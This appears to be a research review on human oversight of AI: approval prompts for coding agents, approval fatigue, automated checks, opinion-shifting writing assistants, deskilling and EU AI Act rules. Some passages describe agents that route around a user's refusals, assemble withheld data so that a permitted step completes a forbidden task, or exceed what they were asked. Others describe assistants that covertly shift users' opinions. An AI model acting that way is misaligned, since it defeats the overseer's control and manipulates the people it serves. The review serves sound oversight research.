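None of the studies compared people who saw an explanation with people who saw the same suggestion without one. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had the fullest explanation, since they saw the risk factors and had training in how the scores worked. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it did, but nobody knows how they would have done without that information. In the embolism study, a heat map came with every positive alert, so the study can't show whether the heat maps helped radiologists learn when to trust the AI, encouraged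 them to accept false alarms, or made no difference.

There is better evidence on the wording of advice. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that a recommendation makes leniency less risky for judges, who can cite the recommendation if the defendant commits another crime. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for the shorter sentences given to sex offenders in Virginia.

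De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways an explanation might have changed the Allegheny results. If the software had displayed the inputs to each score, workers might have noticed that a family's history was missing and reported the fault. Or they might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records, and checking those records is probably how they avoided many of the errors.

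## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may get dozens of permission prompts an hour, most of them for harmless steps such as listing the files in a folder, whereas a radiologist gets one AI alert at a time and can compare it with the scan. Reading each prompt carefully takes up time the agent should be saving. One software practitioner complained to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

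An agent's steps also depend on each other, but an approval prompt normally covers only the next one. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the prompt alone that the file contains the rows they wanted to withhold.

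When a user rejects an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to choose between refusing one command and ruling out a whole approach.

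### What serves as an explanation

Suppose an agent has to remove duplicate customer records from a database. Before it starts, it can present a plan to make a backup, treat records with the same email address as duplicates, and delete the older ones. The user might notice that couples often share an email address and correct the plan before the agent deletes anything. But the agent may later depart from the plan.

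Once the agent is working, a prompt can describe the next action in ordinary language ("delete 412 records"). If the agent writes the description, the agent may leave out something important. A list of changes, which shows each line of a file before and after an edit, is more exact but can run to hundreds of lines. A log records everything the agent has done, in order, but the user has to work out which earlier steps matter now.

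Lists of changes and plans are the most informative for users, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), but products show them mainly for approving file edits and whole plans. Most prompts show a raw command on a single line. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of these cases, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

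Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better prompt can help. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
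| Details, the user's restriction and a log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

For the invoices, the combined statement said that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user had to notice on their own that this broke the restriction.

The share of safe requests people approved and the share of unsafe ones they rejected add up to 137% with the short description and 162% with the combined statement. People were therefore better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones with the combined statement, an improvement that many explanations of classifier predictions fail to produce. A likely reason is that these prompts, unlike a heat map, gave people facts they didn't have.

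Most of the improvement came from adding information. After statistical adjustment, the combined statement's effect could lie anywhere from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The better prompts took about twice as long to judge as the short description, so 100 prompts would take 55 minutes instead of 27. People who had to answer 100 might also read less carefully than volunteers who answered 12.

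### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The rejection rate for plans suggests that users engage with them more than with individual prompts. It doesn't show that they judge plans well, since rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes. The approval rate for prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, someone who judged every prompt perfectly would also approve 97%.

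Other figures are more direct evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these prompts turned off. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of 107 practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

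Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily check the agents' actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code doesn't replace checking the action, because a deleted folder or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code.

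To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. An automated check, which reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

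The testers also added little to the check. They stopped only six commands that it allowed, while it blocked 800 that a tester approved. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, the share stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was studying its own product, however, and benefits if customers leave its agents running for longer. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose from a bad command than developers working on their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from those who saw it early.

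The 89% figure is also not enough for a buyer to judge the check, because Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands its check blocked in the test. A check that blocked every command would score 100%. These results are therefore better evidence that people overlook dangerous prompts than that the check is a good replacement.

Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

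### Rules written in advance

A user who always answers a permission prompt the same way could turn that answer into a rule. Many products offer an "Always Allow" button for this, but 13 of the 16 users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they clicked it just to get rid of prompts. The paper's alternative limits each such permission to a specific boundary instead of allowing the whole tool.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission rules with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

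One group approved or denied every action. The second group did this only for actions that an AI model had decided needed approval. The third group set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
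| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people approved 133 when the agent asked. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, because none of the tasks required that information. But people didn't know what the agent would do, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

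When the agent asked for approval, the rule-writers approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. This may be partly because people who disliked an action had already chosen "never", so the agent didn't ask them about it. That can't explain why the rule-writers stopped fewer actions overall, since the 40% shown for them in the table includes the actions their rules blocked.

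Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad of a lounge pass they hadn't asked for. But Yan had also asked participants about the same actions beforehand. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

Even a good automated check achieves little if it only refers dangerous actions to a user who will approve them. In the test of automated review, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, who then approved 46% of them. Claude Code's check instead blocks a risky action, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user.

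Participants in Yan's study risked no real money or privacy, and one short session can't show how people would refine their rules over months. Yan assigned all of the last participants to the rules group, though the result was similar among those who had joined earlier. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in protection.

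### Checking work after the agent has acted

Developers approve nearly every prompt, but they often object to what the agent produces. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, collected from developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 46%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. Only 59% of agent-written code ended up in the saved versions of the projects, mainly because developers chose not to keep the rest.

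Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The developers also wanted agents to pause more often, and 57% wanted them to ask when instructions were ambiguous. However, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of the turns that Baumann and colleagues recorded.

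Correcting an agent after it acts works well for code, which the developer can discard, but not for a deleted database with no backup. It also works only if the developer notices the problem. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers, some participants treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is wrong. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in tests didn't catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%.

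Most of the people who missed the defect had checked something. The table shows the 71 cases along the main route to a fix. Two more people fixed the defect in other ways.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the built-in tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

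In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. But the user has to think of refunds before they can test them, just as they have to think of a step to notice that it is missing from a reasoning trace.

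People who missed the defect rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They also spent less time on the task, 5.8 minutes on average compared with 10.8 for those who fixed the defect. Skill seemed to matter, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. When the hidden defect came right after a task whose tests had failed, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Fix rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and people may check a real project more carefully than a short exercise.

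### Automating approvals or supporting the overseer

One response to these problems is to let software handle routine approvals and save people's attention for plans and irreversible steps. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a person stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, and each prompt takes five seconds. Stopping one dangerous command would then take about 7,350 prompts and ten hours. If software filtered out enough harmless commands that one prompt in 20 was dangerous, it would take about 147 prompts and 12 minutes.

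People might also pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough. The remaining prompts would also need to explain the action's consequences, as the better prompts did in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and state whether the user can undo the action.

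The software would also have to pick the right decisions to show people. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on this using real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something. In one, the agent was about to delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. Even with a method that organised the evidence for the models, the best one scored about 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decision the user should check. It seems easier for software to spot a destructive command than to work out what the user wanted.

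Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent requires sustained attention, an up-to-date understanding of what it is doing, and skill at the task, and that using AI for long periods weakens all three. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they want developers to give the supervisor's needs as much weight as the agent's capabilities.

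The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. A tired user approves a plan because it is well written and easy to skim. If the company counts approvals as successes and trains the agent on them, the agent will produce more plans that are easy to approve, and users will examine them even less. This could happen without anyone intending it, though the paper doesn't show that it has.

Some proposed remedies change the interface. It could ask users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, group related actions into one review, or ask users what assumption their approval depends on when the stakes are high. Other remedies change the job by adding breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and a rule that people must not benefit from approving an action. Employers could also plant known errors to see whether people catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

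Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to keep track of. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but point out that a tired person may not read them and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long.

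They support their case with earlier research and don't test the remedies together. In practice, users who dislike interruptions can often turn them off, as many Claude Code users already do. Extra questions might therefore reduce oversight unless designers reserve them for the few actions that matter most.

The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on what agents may do without approval, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The main question is whether people who no longer see the routine steps will understand the work well enough to judge a plan or an irreversible action.

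The case for automation would be stronger if independent tests on real projects showed that the checks block few harmless actions, and that the dangerous ones they miss are rare and mostly reversible. Evidence that people judge plans just as well after months without routine prompts would also strengthen it. If their judgement declines, or if they stop looking for problems because the check hasn't flagged any (a form of automation bias), that would favour Mitchell's approach. Evidence that the most serious errors are departures from what the user wanted would also favour that approach, since the user is often the only one who can recognise them.

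Employers could collect some of this evidence by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and flawed plans in everyday work. They would also have to track how often people reject sound actions and plans, because someone who rejected everything would catch every planted one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees instead of improving the system.

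## Human agency: control, opinions and skill

Whether someone who approves an AI's actions is in control of them depends on what "control" means. People use "agency" to mean at least four things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

| Sense of agency | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | May the person override the AI? | Read the rules of the job |
| Feeling of control | Does the decision or text feel like their own? | Ask them |
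| Actual influence | Does their judgement affect the result? | Vary the AI's suggestion and see whether the result simply follows it |
| Independent judgement | Can they do the task without the AI? | Test them without it |

Suppose a radiologist has trained in a hospital where the embolism software is always on. She signs every report and may reject any alert. She feels in charge because she opens each scan, checks the area the heat map highlights and makes up her mind. But in a year she has accepted every alert, including the false ones, and has never found a clot that the software missed. The software alone would have made the same diagnoses. When it breaks down for a day, she overlooks clots that she never learned to find. She has authority and feels in control, but she has little influence over the diagnoses and can't judge scans well without the AI.

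Explanations don't necessarily give people influence either. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish perceptual agency (understanding how a system works) from behavioural agency (being able to steer it). A video app that says "recommended because of your recent searches" offers only perceptual agency. Their mock-up of a video feed adds a slider for how much searches should count and an icon on each video showing which kind of data mattered most. The 19 people who tried it could discuss whether they wanted such controls, but a mock-up can't show how much influence the controls would give them over a real feed.

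### Feeling like the author

Which part of a text writers want to control depends on what they see as their main contribution. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, interviewed 15 writers and found that academic and other non-fiction writers cared most about their ideas. Many were happy for an AI to improve the wording. Fiction writers cared more about the sentences, and one novelist felt more ownership of how sentences are built than of ideas, which are often "out in the ether".

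Writers also gave up control more readily when they were short of time or the text was unimportant. One would let an AI do almost all the work on a routine email but treat it as an editor on an important project. Another saw the irony of pressing Tab to write "Yours sincerely" but happily accepted the autocomplete suggestion.

The writers named four interface choices that help them feel in control:

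- **Suggestions instead of direct edits:** they can accept, modify or reject text before it enters the draft.
- **The final say:** nothing the AI writes stays without their agreement.
- **An off switch:** they can silence the AI while they concentrate and turn it back on when they edit.
- **Switches for particular corrections:** a novelist who joins sentences with commas on purpose can stop the AI from "fixing" them.

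Interviews can show what writers value, but not whether these features work. The editor that Zhang and colleagues built for emails, proposals and cover letters had the first two of these features and offered help only on request. Writers' sense of ownership, on a scale of 1 to 7, was still about 1.0 points lower for the proposal and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email they wrote without AI. Some of this difference may be due to the type of document.

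Their test of style matching is stronger, because they randomly chose who would get it. About half the participants supplied a sample of their own writing, and the AI imitated its style. This raised their sense of ownership by 0.43 points. But it also raised the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points, where the average was already close to 30%.

This isn't necessarily bad, since someone who has decided what to say may be glad to have sentences that sound like them. But it means designers can't use a writer's feeling of ownership to measure how much influence the writer had.

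### Suggestions that shift opinions

Writers can also come to share an AI's opinions while feeling that they are in charge. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others used a one-sided writing assistant like the one in Bhat and colleagues' interviews. The assistant's suggestions presented social media as good for society in one group and as bad in the other.

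People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote without one. Convenience explains some of this difference. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good), and assisted posts written in under 160 seconds were 0.38 points closer to the assistant's side than posts written without help. But the difference was still 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is enough time to write five sentences.

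In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those who had used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers in the other direction by a similar amount. Convenience can't easily explain these shifts, because no assistant suggested answers during the survey.

Most of the writers did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were one-sided or that it had influenced their views. When the assistant argued against their own view, 30% said its suggestions were not balanced, and only 10% did when it argued for their view. At most about a third in either case thought the assistant had affected their argument. It influenced their views even though they could reject any suggestion and, on average, wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any AI text.

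Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the experiment is good evidence that the suggestions caused the difference between the groups. But they didn't measure opinions beforehand, so the results can't show how much each person's opinion changed. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, did measure opinions beforehand and also tested whether warnings help, in two experiments with 2,582 people.

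In the first experiment reported by Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those whose autocomplete favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote without AI. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had less effect on another group, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

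Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards the AI's view. They aren't a random group, because they chose to reject the suggestions. But people who reject every argument for standardised tests are probably more opposed to the tests than average, which would make a shift in favour harder to find.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier position towards its side, while people without one didn't move. Warning some people about the bias beforehand and telling others straight afterwards didn't reduce the shift.

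Warnings may fail because the shift in opinion doesn't depend on believing the AI. People sometimes infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so someone who has just written three sentences in favour of fracking may conclude that they somewhat support it, even if they know the software was biased. Alternatively, the suggestions may make one side's arguments easier to remember. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Williams-Ceci suggests trying warnings beside each biased suggestion, which the experiments didn't test.

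Both teams made their assistants deliberately one-sided, so a typical writing assistant would probably have a smaller effect. They also measured opinions soon after people finished writing, and it is unknown whether the shifts last. Repeated use could make the shifts larger, or people could return to their old views by the next day.

### Skill without the AI

The evidence on whether doctors lose skill comes mainly from a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose work Sánchez reviews, studied four centres in Poland that introduced software for spotting possible growths. They measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived (226 of 795 examinations) and 22.4% in the three months after (145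 of 648).

The 19 doctors were experienced, but they may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight growths and searched less carefully when it was off. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the two periods and still found a drop, but they had no similar centres without the software for comparison. Introducing the software at randomly chosen times in different centres, as Wang and Baiocchi propose for studying repeated exposure to algorithms, would give a much clearer answer. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention, which they might correct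 within days without the software.

A drop in unaided performance also has to be weighed against the software's benefits. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, similar software raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A hospital that always used it could therefore find more adenomas, even if its doctors had become worse at finding them unaided. The loss would matter when the software was unavailable or missed a growth.

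People who are still learning have less skill to lose, but the AI may stop them from acquiring it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete coding tasks with Trio, a Python library they didn't know. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assistant group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

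The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them, which gave them practice. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer needs to supervise a coding agent.

Because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, their experiment shows that access to it reduced what people learned in that session, but the quiz came straight after the task, so we can't tell whether the gap would last. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who let it write most of the code generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions scored 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, and programmers who tend to ask why code works might learn more with or without AI. The exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is better evidence that explanations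 can teach, because people randomly assigned to receive contrastive explanations later made better choices unaided.

People may also learn the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images in a made-up medical task with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about certain images. When the volunteers later did the task alone, they tended to make the same errors. A test of unaided skill should therefore record which errors people make, as well as how many.

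Surveys cover many more kinds of work but provide weaker evidence. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in jobs such as teaching, programming and administration. People with more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

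This shows how people describe their thinking, not how well they think. Someone who reports less effort may be skipping an important check, or may have correctly judged that a meeting summary doesn't need one. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more had lower critical thinking scores. Using AI may have weakened their thinking, but people who dislike thinking hard may also use AI more. Because the survey measured AI use and critical thinking at the same time, it can't show which came first.

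### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
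- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The Act also requires organisations that use such a system to have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Of the four senses of agency, the Act is clearest about formal authority. Its requirement that oversight be effective is also meant to secure influence, but Article 14 doesn't set a test of effectiveness, such as the share of wrong suggestions that overseers must catch.

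Its treatment of automation bias may be weak if providers read it as a duty to warn people. Warnings made no difference to the writers in Williams-Ceci's experiment, and in a trial described earlier, serious errors in an AI's suggestions misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A provider could do more by showing users where the system tends to fail, or by making its suggestions easier to check.

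Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover most medical devices that use AI | 2 August 2028 |

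A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design has not changed significantly. The amendment also softened a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

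Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. This right covers most Annex III systems, and it applies when a decision based on a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

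Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because of a credit score produced by an AI. The applicant could ask the bank how the score influenced the refusal and what else counted. Unlike most explanations in the experiments, this one comes after the decision, so it can't help the loan officer judge the score, but it can help the applicant challenge the refusal. Faithfulness matters a great deal here because if the bank blames a short credit history when the score really depended on the applicant's postcode, the applicant may spend a year trying to fix the wrong problem. A patient whose diagnosis came from embolism software would probably have no right to such an explanation, because most medical devices fall under Annex I.

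It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amendment didn't postpone it, so under the Act's general timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

### Does mandatory oversight legitimise flawed systems?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government, and argues that such policies can make matters worse. Some of them ban fully automated decisions, while others require that officials keep their discretion or have meaningful input.

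He first cites research suggesting that people are bad at the job these policies give them, because they often accept wrong advice and override right advice. He then argues that if a government can say an official makes the final decision, it can more easily adopt an algorithm that is too inaccurate or unfair to use alone. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame, although the managers who bought the algorithm and the company that built it had more power to prevent the error.

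Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. In his view, the public should then be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the official and let the algorithm decide.

Much of the later evidence supports the first step. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and Anthropic's testers stopped few of the dangerous commands they saw. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected many scores that were too low, probably because they could consult the original records. People can therefore be useful overseers in some conditions. This is consistent with Green's demand for evidence in each case, but not with a general claim that oversight fails.

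The second step, that oversight rules lead governments to adopt flawed algorithms, is harder to test because it requires knowing what the same governments would have done without those rules. They might have rejected the algorithms or used them with no human check.

One reply to Green is that overseers do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility, slow a process down or treat the people affected with dignity. A defendant may want to explain their circumstances to a judge even if the judge predicts reoffending no better than an algorithm. Poor accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that oversight is useless. But this reply doesn't help much if the judge is too busy to listen, and Green worries about people taking responsibility for decisions they can't really influence.

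Others accept that overseers are unreliable and try to specify what would make them better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers need the power to change what the system does, enough information about the situation, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. A tired person with a stop button has the power to intervene but may lack control over their own behaviour. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes that institutions treat overseers with the same distrust that democracies apply to officials, for instance by making them justify their decisions and answer for them. Like Green, Laux relies on institutions to check whether the person in the loop is doing any good.

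Sánchez points out that an overseer can satisfy an oversight rule by countersigning the AI's recommendation without examining it, and suggests that institutions track how often people override the AI and regularly test them without it. The override rate alone is ambiguous, as were the approval rates for coding agents. Unaided tests would show whether overseers could still do the job, but nobody yet knows how often to test them or how large a drop in performance should cause concern.
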